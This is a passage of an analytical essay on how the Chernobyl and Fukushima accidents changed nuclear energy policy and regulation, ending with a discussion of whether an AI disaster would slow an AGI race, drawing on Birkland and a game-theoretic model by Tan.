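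The environment was one of the first subjects on which Ukrainians could criticise Moscow fairly safely. A movement called Green World formed in 1987, and Chernobyl became an argument for independence, because decisions made in Moscow had poisoned Ukrainian land. In 1990 Ukraine's parliament banned the construction of new reactors for five years. The country became independent in 1991, ran short of energy, and lifted the ban in 1993.

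Ukraine kept nuclear power after Chernobyl, although the accident helped bring down the Soviet Union. Ukraine now gets more than half its electricity from nuclear power, according to the Kennan Institute, which remarks that the countries closest to Chernobyl seem least affected by its memory. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* (2016) reported that Ukraine was preparing to extend the lives of its Soviet-era reactors, 12 of which would reach the end of their 30-year design lives by 2020.

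### How many reactors did the accident prevent?

These histories can't show how many reactors the world would have built without Chernobyl. In *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (2014), the economist Zsuzsanna Csereklyei estimated the accident's effect from the nuclear capacity that 31 countries began building each year between 1965 and 2009. Csereklyei found that Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide, whereas Three Mile Island did not.

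In the working paper behind the article, *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2013), Csereklyei predicted each country's construction starts from its energy use, its starts in the previous year, and fixed differences between countries. She then checked whether starts fell short of the prediction after each accident. She included energy use to separate the effect of an accident from that of weak demand. To account for costs, she added interest rates and inflation where she had the data. Neither made a significant difference, and the Chernobyl effect remained.

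Her main estimate is −0.82 on a logarithmic scale. She takes this to mean that new capacity would have been 82 per cent higher without the accident, but the correct conversion from logarithms gives about 127 per cent. Allowing for a steady worldwide decline shrinks the estimate to −0.54, or about 72 per cent. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how fast construction was declining anyway, and her own figures show construction weakening from 1976 or 1977.

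Nobody knows how long an accident's effect lasts, so Csereklyei tried 30,504 combinations of durations for each country and kept the one that fitted best. This method makes it easy to attribute to an accident a slowdown that had other causes. The estimated Chernobyl effect is very large for France, but Csereklyei suspects it mostly reflects surplus capacity. The estimate for Italy is almost zero because the study counts construction starts, and Italy's main decision was to close plants. Like the national histories, the results show no visible relation between how long the effect lasted and how far a country's capital was from Chernobyl.

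In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) counted the working reactors in all 34 countries that have ever had one. They compared the average number of reactors each country added per year, net of closures, before and after 1986. They classed 15 of the countries as democracies, based on a standard rating for 1985.

| Change in reactors added per country per year | Simple comparison | Allowing for income per head | Allowing for each country's own trend |
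|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 countries | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 other countries | 0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

Growth fell most in the democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985. Makarin and colleagues' estimates leave out electricity demand, interest rates and building costs. They rely on income, trends and, above all, timing, since growth dropped abruptly just after the accident.

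The drop in new American reactors after Chernobyl is weaker evidence of the accident's effect than it seems, because reactors take years to build. American utilities had almost stopped ordering them by 1975, so the supply of new ones would have run out around 1990 even without Chernobyl. In Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), the economist Alex Tabarrok finds it surprising that Three Mile Island had so little effect on American construction and Chernobyl so much. The delay between ordering a reactor and switching it on explains most of that difference.

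The contrast between democracies and other countries also has a rival explanation in how fast electricity demand was growing. Most of the democracies were rich countries where demand was growing slowly, while the other group included China and South Korea, where it was growing very fast.

### Coal, oil and the use of a disaster

Makarin and colleagues think democracies reacted more strongly partly because coal and oil interests exploited the accident. In the United States, fossil fuel companies' donations to congressional candidates rose by about 40 per cent relative to those of other firms in the 1986 election cycle, though this estimate is statistically weak. Members of Congress who received more of this money were more likely to vote against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but not before. Newspapers that had carried more fossil fuel advertising also published more anti-nuclear articles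 after the accident, although the companies did not buy more advertisements.

In Britain, Labour MPs sponsored by miners' unions each gave about one and a half more anti-nuclear speeches a year after Chernobyl than other MPs did. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and the miners' MPs did not start talking more about hospitals or clean air, so a general concern for public health is an unlikely explanation. The increase began only in 1987, as the general election approached.

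This is good evidence that interest groups used the accident, but poor evidence that they stopped many reactors. The British government approved Sizewell B despite the speeches, and in America there were no new orders for Congress to block. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), found a bigger slowdown in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. Lobbying could explain this, but a country with plenty of coal also has less need for reactors.

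### The cost of burning fossil fuel instead

When a country builds fewer reactors, it usually burns more coal and gas, and the fine particles in the smoke shorten lives. Makarin and colleagues estimate the loss in four steps:

1. Chernobyl reduced growth by 0.301 reactors per country per year. Over 34 countries and 38 years, that comes to about 389 missing reactors.
2. Satellite data from 2001 to 2020 suggest that a new nuclear plant reduces haze in the nearest city by about a fifth. This estimate leaves out China, where the drop was larger.
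3. Published formulas convert haze into fine particles, and particles into life expectancy. With the population nearby, this gives about 816,000 years of life saved per plant.
4. Multiplying the two results gives about 318 million lost years of life, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain.

They do not estimate the number of deaths. The figure of four million comes from the investment writer Joachim Klement, who divided the total years of life lost by a lifespan of 80 years in *Chernobyl killed 4 million people*. Air pollution usually shortens a life by only some years, so the same total could mean several times as many early deaths.

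Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take the 318 million literally. Their pollution data start fifteen years after the accident, and they assume that the missing plants would have been near at least as many people as existing plants are. There are other reasons to think the total is much too high. The first step of the calculation counts reactors, but the third counts whole plants, many of which have two or more reactors. The life expectancy formula assumes that people breathe the dirtier air all their lives, but a plant missing only since 2010 could not have had that effect on anyone. The American figure assumes 173 missing reactors, although American utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before Chernobyl.

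The paper's conclusion that Chernobyl did more harm through air pollution than through radiation is much more certain than its estimate of the years of life lost. Even 1 per cent of that estimate would be about three million years, which by the paper's figures is the loss from not building only four plants. Radiation will have taken about 760,000 years of life if Chernobyl eventually causes 38,000 cancer deaths, the top of Elisabeth Cardis's range for Europe, and each shortens a life by 20 years. Tabarrok thinks the paper's life expectancy index is on the high side but accepts that Chernobyl killed more people through air pollution than through radiation. That seems right if the accident prevented even a modest number of plants from being built near large cities.

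### Fewer reactors or safer ones

A government can reduce the risk from nuclear power by making each reactor less likely to fail or by having fewer reactors. Soviet engineers altered the RBMKs to make failure less likely. Italy closed its plants, which removed the danger they posed but did not make reactors in other countries safer.

Many democracies took a middle course, building few new reactors and running the old ones for longer. Makarin and colleagues find that the average reactor in a democracy became almost four years older than it would have been if democracies had followed the same path as other countries. Using past accident reports, they also predict that risk in democracies rose by about a quarter of the average. But their prediction uses only a reactor's age and the generation of its design, so it does not account for improvements engineers have made since the reactor opened.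 American plants' safety records improved after the mid-1980s, even as the plants aged.

It is easier to show that the slowdown delayed better designs. Newer reactors can cool themselves for a time without pumps or operators, using water that flows down under gravity. Engineers expect these designs to suffer between 3 and 60 cases of core damage per 100 million years of operation, compared with about 1,000 for the older generation. The older figure, equal to one case per 100,000 years, looks optimistic, since power reactors had run for only about 4,000 years in total when Chernobyl became the second to suffer a disaster of this kind. Even if all the estimates are too low, the newer designs are very probably safer, and countries that stopped building reactors did not get them.

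Hinton mainly wants AI companies to prove that their models are safe, and he has rejected stopping the technology. After a blackout caused by AI, a frightened government might find it quicker to ban certain AI systems, much as Italy gave up its reactors after Chernobyl. The companies could then keep selling the same models in other countries without making them safer.

### When refusing is reasonable

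Comparing power sources by lost years of life leaves out other things that voters may reasonably care about. Unlike coal smoke, a reactor accident can make a region uninhabitable, as Chernobyl did. Reactors also leave waste that will be dangerous for thousands of years, and some countries have used civilian programmes to get closer to a bomb. A democracy is entitled to refuse a technology for such reasons, even if it ends up worse off in some ways. In Austria, opposition to nuclear power has become part of the national identity, according to *The rejection of nuclear energy in Austria*. Some Austrian politicians had wanted to lift the 1978 ban, but Kirchhof notes that they finally dropped the idea after Chernobyl.

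Cost is another legitimate reason, though opposition can raise it. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics. Objectors can cause delays, which increase interest costs. A country may therefore conclude that reactors are too expensive partly because many of its citizens opposed them.

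The case for respecting the decision to reject nuclear power is strongest in Denmark, where people argued about the alternatives for a decade. It is weaker in Italy, where voters decided the industry's future by answering three narrow legal questions eighteen months after a frightening accident. But Italians can change their minds, and Clean Energy Wire reports that energy prices and climate change have renewed interest in nuclear power there.

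The argument from democracy has a limit, because smoke and fallout cross borders. After 1985 Danish power stations burned mostly coal, and some of the pollution blew over Sweden. Sweden ran two reactors at Barsebäck, about 20 kilometres across the water from Copenhagen. Danes could not vote on the reactors, and their government spent years pressing Sweden to close them. The second one shut in 2005.

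## Fukushima, 2011: phase-outs, new regulators and reversals

The next accident on Chernobyl's scale happened 25 years later in Japan, a rich democracy whose first reactors were American designs. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. In 2008 the plant's operator had calculated that a wave of that size was possible. Germany responded by closing its reactors, and Japan stopped all of its own and set up an independent regulator. By 2026 Japan's government wanted more nuclear power again, but the regulator still decided which reactors could run.

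### Three meltdowns in four days

A magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's north-east coast at 14:46. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, and units 1, 2 and 3 were running. Their control rods automatically stopped the chain reaction. The earthquake cut off grid power, and a backup line could not be used because its socket did not fit, according to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). Diesel generators started, powering the cooling pumps.

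The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later. Water rose to 14 metres above sea level, and the ground around units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above it. The sea flooded the generators, the wiring and most of the batteries, and wrecked the pumps that carried heat away to the ocean. Units 2 and 3 also had pumps driven by steam from their reactors, which kept cooling them for longer.

| Reactor | Emergency cooling stopped | Core damage began | Hydrogen explosion |
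|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | About 15:37, 11 March | 18:50, 11 March | 15:36, 12 March |
| Unit 2 | By 13:25, 14 March | 19:20, 14 March | None |
| Unit 3 | 02:42, 13 March | 10:40, 13 March | 11:01, 14 March |

The times of core damage come from TEPCO's computer analysis. Unit 4 had no fuel in its core, but hydrogen from unit 3 flowed into its building through shared ventilation pipes and exploded on 15 March. Staff worked by torchlight with an emergency manual written for situations in which they could still read their instruments. One generator at unit 6, cooled by air rather than seawater, kept working, and units 5 and 6 shut down safely.

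Fukushima and Chernobyl are the only accidents at level 7 on the INES scale. Nobody at Fukushima died of radiation sickness, though the government later attributed one worker's fatal lung cancer to the accident. The evacuation did more immediate harm. The number of evacuees peaked at 160,000, and some faced bullying and discrimination where they resettled (International House of Japan, 2026). More than 40 hospital patients died after staff had to move them, according to AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025). Fukushima prefecture counts more than 2,300 deaths from stress, interrupted medical care and other after-effects of the disaster, though some of these people had fled the earthquake or tsunami rather than the radiation.

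### What TEPCO knew

Floods had already disabled safety equipment at two nuclear plants. In December 1999 a storm drove water over the dykes at Le Blayais, near Bordeaux, and disabled some of the plant's safety pumps. In December 2004 the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded the seawater pumps of a reactor near Madras. No fuel melted in either case. By 2006 TEPCO and Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew that a tsunami could cut all power at Fukushima Daiichi if it reached the plant's ground level.

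A government panel warned in 2002 that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off north-east Japan. In 2008 a TEPCO unit calculated from the panel's assessment that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, Nuclear Engineering International reports. A document for an internal meeting that September called measures against a higher tsunami "indispensable", according to the Japan Disasters Digital Archive's *Document shows TEPCO recognized risk of huge tsunami at Fukushima plant in 2008*. Managers asked outside engineers to study the matter further and built no new defences.

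On 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami, TEPCO told NISA that a tsunami could exceed 10 metres, according to Asia & Japan Watch's *TEPCO warned of big tsunami 4 days prior to March 11*. The Associated Press (2012) obtained the briefing paper, in which the company promised a fuller assessment in seven months.

TEPCO argued that the 2008 figure was only a trial calculation. In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, the company says its analysts used the source of an 1896 tsunami, although no such wave was known to have started off Fukushima. Japanese judges disagreed about whether the tsunami was foreseeable. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, probably the largest damages award in Japanese history. A higher court overturned the order in June 2025 because it found that the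 tsunami was not foreseeable, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. The Supreme Court had taken the same view three months earlier, when it upheld the acquittal of two executives in a criminal case.

The parliamentary commission, by contrast, called the accident "manmade" and foreseeable. The case against the company is stronger than the case against any one executive. The courts had to decide whether particular people were to blame, and one alarming forecast among several looks more persuasive after the event. But TEPCO could have moved a generator uphill or made a room watertight without being sure of the forecast, and the generator at unit 6 shows how much that might have helped. The Onagawa plant, closer to the epicentre, survived a wave of about 13 metres because its builders had put it on higher ground.

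The commission also suspected that the earthquake had caused a small leak in unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. TEPCO had an interest in denying this, because earthquake damage would have raised doubts about every other Japanese reactor. Later studies by the new regulator and the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had disabled important safety equipment.

### A regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

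Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed its first independent commission of inquiry to investigate the accident. The commission spent more than 900 hours interviewing 1,167 people, and used its legal powers to get documents that NISA had failed to hand over. It concluded that the accident resulted from "collusion" between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It also found regulatory capture, meaning that the regulators had come to serve the companies they were supposed to control.

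NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, whose job included promoting nuclear power. NISA told the power companies that their plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of electricity, and then asked the companies to write the justification. NISA also ordered the companies to check their plants against stricter earthquake guidelines by June 2009. TEPCO moved its own deadline to January 2016, and by March 2011 it had made none of the necessary reinforcements to units 1 to 3.

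Preparations for a severe accident were voluntary. In 1991 an official panel had left them to the companies' "technical competency" and "expertise". When regulators began to consider binding rules in 2010, the industry's federation lobbied to slow them down, partly because new rules might help people who were suing to close plants. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States had ordered its nuclear plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site. The commission thought the same measures might have prevented the accident if NISA had passed them on and TEPCO had adopted them.

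In his preface, the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed Japanese culture, including a "reflexive obedience". This is the least convincing part of the report. American engineers and regulators had neglected the warning from Davis-Besse, and the commission's own evidence about lawsuits, lobbying and NISA's place in the ministry explains most of what happened. A country with a different culture could easily make the same mistakes if it let companies write their own safety standards, as the White House accord of 2026 does for AI.

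### Germany returned to its old plan

Germany's decision was less sudden than it looks. The Social Democrats and Greens had turned their phase-out agreement of 2000 into law in 2002, with the last reactor due to close in about 2022. In autumn 2010, Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition postponed the phase-out, giving the older reactors eight more years and the newer ones fourteen, which would have kept some running well into the 2030s.

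Merkel suspended the extension on 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami. The next day her government ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down for three months, and an eighth was already out of service. About 250,000 people demonstrated over the following weeks. On 27 March her party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens.

In May, the government's reactor safety advisers reported that German plants were better protected against floods and power cuts than Fukushima Daiichi had been. A separate commission on the ethics of energy supply still recommended giving up nuclear power within ten years. Merkel, a physicist, said an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk. American officials had dismissed Chernobyl as a Soviet problem, but that explanation did not fit an accident in Japan.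 On 30 June the Bundestag voted for the phase-out by 513 to 79, and the law took effect in August.

The eight reactors never restarted. One more closed in each of 2015, 2017 and 2019, and another three closed at the end of 2021. The last three were due to close at the end of 2022, but the government let them run until 15 April 2023 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut gas supplies.

The accident's effect on Germany depends on which earlier plan the outcome is compared with. The 2010 extension would have kept reactors running for at least another decade. Under the 2002 law, the last reactor would have closed at about the same time as it actually did, although several of the eight would have run for a few years longer. Fukushima ended an extension that was only months old, and Merkel could act within days because Germany already had a phase-out plan, a large protest movement and two parties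 committed to closure.

### Japan's new regulator and slow restarts

Before the accident, Japan's 54 reactors supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. They shut down without any law closing them, because each had to stop for a routine inspection after about 13 months and local governments would not agree to restarts. The last one stopped in May 2012. Two ran again between July 2012 and September 2013, and then Japan had no nuclear power for almost two years.

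The Diet passed a law creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority in June 2012, about two weeks before its own commission reported, so the commission's findings cannot have prompted the law. Critics had for years wanted to separate the regulator from the industry ministry, and the accident made the old arrangement indefensible. The authority opened that September under the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the Diet's approval.

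New standards followed in July 2013 and applied to existing reactors as well as new ones. Owners had to recalculate the largest earthquake and tsunami their plant might face and protect it against both. They also needed mobile generators and pumps, and later a backup control centre in case of a terrorist attack. A reactor could run for 40 years, with one possible extension of 20.

The authority has used its powers. In March 2020 a reactor at Sendai, in southern Japan, had to shut down because its owner had missed the deadline for the backup centre. In 2021 the authority barred TEPCO from running Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, over security failures, and kept the ban in place for more than two years. In 2024 it refused permission to restart a reactor at Tsuruga because an active fault might run beneath it. By contrast, NISA had let TEPCO postpone an earthquake check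 by more than six years.

National politics changed much faster than reactors returned to service. In September 2012 the governing Democratic Party proposed to end nuclear power by the 2030s. It lost an election three months later to the Liberal Democrats, who dropped the idea. Technical reviews of the reactors took years, courts ordered some plants to stop, and local governments hesitated. The first reactor to meet the new standards restarted in August 2015, and by January 2026 fifteen had done so. Owners had decided to scrap 21 of the original 54. The fifteenth restart, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, was TEPCO's first since the accident.

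Japan's current policy dates from February 2025, when the cabinet adopted an energy plan that dropped a promise to depend on nuclear power as little as possible. The plan aims for reactors to supply about 20 per cent of electricity in 2040, compared with less than 10 per cent in 2023. A 2023 law also lets owners exclude the years a reactor stood idle when they count its age, so some could run for more than 60 years after they opened. The law moved the decision on lifetimes from the authority's rules to the industry ministry, which regained a little of the power it lost in 2012. One of the authority's five commissioners voted against the change.

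### Stress tests in Europe and a pause in China

Within two weeks of the accident, European Union leaders asked for "stress tests" of every nuclear plant in the bloc. Operators had to calculate what would happen to each plant in an extreme earthquake or flood, or if it lost all power and cooling. National regulators checked the answers, and then teams from other countries reviewed the regulators' work.

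The European Commission reported in October 2012 that nearly every plant needed improvements, at an estimated cost of €10 billion to €25 billion for 132 reactors. At four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing power. The Commission also found that some countries had still not carried out measures governments had agreed after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. It did not call for any closures and had no power to order them. In 2014 the EU tightened its binding law on nuclear safety and required member states to review one another's plants on a chosen subject at least every six years.

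On 16 March 2011, five days after the accident began, China stopped approving new nuclear plants and ordered inspections of existing plants and those under construction. Approvals resumed in October 2012, but only on the coast and only for designs that met stricter safety standards. China approved 10 or 11 reactors a year from 2022 to 2025, but still none inland. The pause barely reduced the number of reactors in the long run, but it affected where and how China builds them.

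### The Vienna Declaration

In 2013 Switzerland proposed adding a firmer rule to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which sets only general principles. The amendment would have required countries to design new plants to prevent accidents and to limit contamination if one happened, and to use that aim as a guide when improving old plants. The old plants were the difficulty, because most of the world's reactors dated from before Chernobyl or soon after it, and some improvements would have been very expensive.

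The members agreed in 2014 to hold a special conference on the proposal. Most European governments supported it. The United States and Russia were among its opponents, and American officials argued that ratification would take many years and leave countries under different versions of the treaty. When the conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015, the members clearly would not reach a consensus on the proposal. They unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead.

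The declaration keeps most of the Swiss principles. New plants should avoid large releases of radioactive material, and countries should assess old plants regularly and make "reasonably practicable" improvements in good time. But the declaration is not legally binding. The convention's members promised only to report on how they apply the principles, so the declaration, like the convention itself, relies on governments wanting to avoid embarrassment. EU governments, whose interests were similar, had accepted much the same aims as law seven months earlier. A treaty that also needed American and Russian agreement was too ambitious, even after a second accident at level 7.

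### Deaths from coal smoke in Germany

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated the costs and benefits of Germany's ten reactor closures between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning program on demand, fuel prices, weather and power plant output to predict how much electricity each plant would produce in a given hour. They then compared its predictions with and without the closures.

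The closures removed 53.2 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 billion of these, imports 10.2 billion and gas 8.3 billion. Renewables grew by more than enough to fill the gap, as Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* points out, but without the closures they would have displaced coal instead.

Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They value each life at $7.9 million, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death, which puts the cost of the deaths at $8.7 billion. Carbon emissions add $1.8 billion, more expensive fuel and imports $1.6 billion, and illness $0.2 billion. The lower risk of accidents and less waste save only $0.2 billion. The net cost is about $12.2 billion a year.

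These figures are uncertain. The death estimate depends partly on damage figures from Europe Beyond Coal, which campaigns against coal. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from air pollution monitors instead, the deaths cost $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 a year. They call the two results "remarkably consistent", although the monitor result is half the other. The monitor method counted only people within 20 kilometres of a plant, so it should give a lower number, but nobody knows how much lower. In the published article, which uses data up to 2019, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the total at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

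The lower risk of an accident does not appear to justify that cost. Jarvis and colleagues assume that the phase-out brought closures forward by ten years, which reduced reactor operation in each of 21 years. At $12 billion a year, the total cost would be about $250 billion. A Fukushima-sized accident might cost as much as $750 billion, so the phase-out would break even only if Germany had otherwise faced a one-in-three chance of such an accident over the period. They cite an estimate that the whole world has an even chance of one every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so its own chance over 21 years comes to about 1 per cent at most. Using the lowest published estimate of the phase-out's cost, the break-even chance falls to roughly one in ten, which is still far above 1 per cent.

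An accident in Germany could cost more than Fukushima, because winds carried most of Fukushima's fallout out to sea and Germany has densely populated land on all sides. But it would have to cost about ten times as much to change the study's result. The result depends more on the study's decision to compare the phase-out with keeping the reactors open, since the law of 2002 would have closed several of them within a few years anyway. Fukushima should be blamed only for the years by which it brought the closures forward. The EU also caps carbon emissions from power stations, so cuts elsewhere probably offset some of Germany's extra emissions.

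Mark Delucchi, a research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected in Grist that everyone already knew coal did more harm than nuclear power, and that the important question was how much nuclear power the world should have once it stops burning fossil fuels. Jarvis replied that the German debate had been about prices and carbon, and had hardly considered air pollution. Delucchi's question is bigger, but Germany could have closed its coal plants before debating its reactors.

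### Deaths in cold weather in Japan

Japan replaced its nuclear power mostly with imported gas, coal and oil, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) examined whether the higher prices caused deaths. Regional power companies had relied on nuclear power to different degrees, so price increases varied widely by region, reaching up to 38 per cent. The study compared prices, electricity use, temperatures and deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities.

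Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. Neidell and colleagues attribute at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. They conclude that stopping the reactors killed more people than the accident did.

The cities contain 28 per cent of Japan's population, so simple scaling would give about 4,600 deaths nationwide, well above the roughly 2,300 that Fukushima prefecture now counts. But the figure for the cities alone is below the prefecture's count, so the conclusion holds only if higher prices also killed many people in the rest of the country.

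As prices rose, the government also urged people to save electricity, and He and Tanaka (2023) found in *Energy Saving May Kill* that these appeals explain most of the fall in consumption. They too found extra deaths, but mainly on very hot days, when people left the air conditioning off. Expensive oil and a weaker yen caused some of the price rise, though Japan would have needed less imported fuel if its reactors had been running. But Neidell and colleagues leave out deaths caused by smoke from the extra fossil fuel, which would add to the total.

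Japan stopped its reactors to prevent another accident, so comparing these deaths with those from the accident also doesn't settle whether the shutdown was right. The government had just learned that its regulator had not made companies protect their plants against a large tsunami. A short shutdown was easy to defend, but it is much harder to justify keeping nearly all the reactors idle for more than four years, including those on coasts with a smaller tsunami risk.

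### Which changes lasted

Public support for the phase-outs faded within about a decade. In a 2015 survey that Jarvis and colleagues cite, 81 per cent of Germans supported their country's phase-out. When Germany's last reactors closed in April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 per cent opposed the decision. In Japan, an *Asahi Shimbun* poll in February 2023 found, for the first time since the accident, that a majority favoured restarting reactors.

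High energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine help explain the timing of the reversals. Deschenes (2022) noted in *Out of phase* that South Korea had paused its phase-out because of concerns about energy security. Belgium repealed its 2003 phase-out law in 2025. But fear does not always fade at the same rate, and Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025.

A government's ability to reverse its decision depends partly on the condition of the reactors. Japanese owners kept most of their idle reactors in working order, so a new government could allow restarts, while German companies began to dismantle theirs. Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the German phase-out a serious strategic mistake in January 2026, but his government had no plan to reopen the plants.

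The safety reforms have lasted better than the promises to give up nuclear power. European plants kept the equipment they had added after the stress tests, and Japan's regulator survived a change of government and a reversal of energy policy. A government that wants to restart reactors benefits from a strict regulator, because local people may not accept a restart without one.

Power companies may have changed less. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have selected earthquake data improperly when it applied to restart its Hamaoka plant, which is on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The Nuclear Regulation Authority suspended its review of the plant.

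## Would an AI disaster move governments the same way?

Reactor accidents led to lasting reform mainly where organised groups already wanted it and had specific proposals. Many such groups now want AI reform, so a disaster would not catch Hinton's side unprepared. But an AI disaster would differ from a reactor accident in politically important ways. There is also a serious economic argument that competition between AI developers would offset much of the fear a disaster caused.

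### Who turns up after a disaster

In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He used news coverage and testimony to Congress to find out who spoke up after each event and what they wanted.

Earthquakes and hurricanes are useful to compare because both wreck buildings and no company defends either one. Seismologists and engineers had formed a lobby for reducing earthquake damage, and Congress set up a national programme for that purpose in 1977. After an earthquake, the lobby asked for research and stronger buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable lobby, so after a storm Congress talked mostly about relief money.

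After an oil spill or nuclear accident, environmental groups try to use the event as evidence against the whole industry, while companies try to confine the blame to one ship or plant. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already well organised before Three Mile Island, so the accident added to an existing dispute. Birkland's comparison has the least evidence on nuclear power, because Three Mile Island was the only American reactor accident of its size. Birkland and Kathryn Schwaeble later wrote in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy areas.

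The politics of AI in 2026 look more like those of oil than those of hurricanes, because AI has campaigners, a rich industry and several bills waiting in Congress. But after a blackout, utilities and security companies would lobby too. They already know what they would ask for, and it doesn't include licensing frontier models.

### A race in which the size of the disaster drops out

Finance researcher Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a frightening disaster would probably not slow the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Tan assumes that there are two rivals, that whoever deploys first gets almost all of the prize, and that a catastrophe would hit both equally.

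In a toy example with invented numbers, deploying first is worth 100 and being beaten is worth 0. Both sides also bear the same expected loss from a catastrophe, which is its probability multiplied by the damage, because the loser suffers the winner's catastrophe too.

| Expected loss to each side | Deploying first | Being beaten | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | −20 | 100 |
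| 80 | 20 | −80 | 100 |
| 150 | −50 | −150 | 100 |

In the bottom row, deploying is a terrible bet, but being beaten is still worse by 100. A developer who compares only these two outcomes will deploy no matter how large the loss becomes.

Tan's full version adds the cost of building the system, *I*, and the share of the prize that the loser gets, *S*. If the prize is worth *V*, the chance that the system is safe is π, and a catastrophe costs each side *D*, then:

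- Deploying first pays (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*.
- Being beaten pays *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The term (1 − π)*D* appears in both lines, so it cancels out. As long as the loser's share *S* is below half, deploying first is better than being beaten whenever *V* is greater than *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π). But deploying first has a positive expected value only when *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π). Between those two values, a developer deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

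Suppose the system costs 10 to build, has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and leaves the loser of the race with nothing. If each side would lose 500 in a catastrophe, the suicide region, meaning the range of prizes for which racing is both rational and ruinous, runs from 12.5 to 137.5. If the loss would be 1,000, the region extends to 262.5, so it widens as people have more to fear.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A Cold War government that did not attack could expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. That fits the Cuban missile crisis well. An AI developer that waits has no such protection if its rival goes ahead.

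An AI accident could even speed up the race if each developer thinks itself safer than the other. Suppose a company believes its own system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 30 per cent chance. If deploying first is worth 100 and a catastrophe would do each side 500 in harm, the expected value of deploying first is 100 − 50 = 50 and that of being beaten is −150, a gap of 200. If an accident then persuades the company that a catastrophe would do 1,000 in harm, the two values fall to 0 and −300, and the gap grows to 300. By this reasoning, the people most worried about AI would have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan sees the same reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

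### When Tan thinks a warning would work

Tan accepts a large exception, which is that a warning shot would slow the race if it led governments to impose liability or make the winner share the prize.

Liability works because only the company that deploys has to pay. Under Tan's scheme, a developer would deposit money before deploying a system and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. In the toy example, an expected penalty of more than 100 would remove the reason to go first. Tan prefers a penalty equal to the two sides' combined loss, which is twice the loss to each. With an expected loss of 80 each, the payoff from deploying first would be 20 − 160 = −140, which is worse than being beaten.

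Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of human extinction, but a deposit for the kind of event Hinton describes would be manageable. Official estimates put the 2003 blackout's cost to the United States at between $4 billion and $10 billion, and the largest AI companies could afford to deposit double that.

Sharing the prize equally would remove the reason to race, because each side would get 50 minus the expected loss no matter who deployed first. In 2020, researchers proposed a voluntary version called a windfall clause, in which an AI company promises in advance to give away part of any enormous profits.

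Tan's argument conflicts with Hinton's less than it first appears to, because it leaves open whether a disaster could make governments act. It does narrow down which actions would matter. A law that makes companies pay for recklessness might slow the race, but a summit that only produces agreement that the disaster was terrible would not.

A government can impose liability on companies inside its own borders, but Tan describes the two players as sovereign, and no authority can collect a deposit from both Washington and Beijing. Countries would need a treaty instead, and only the undemanding nuclear treaties came quickly.

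### If both sides could stop

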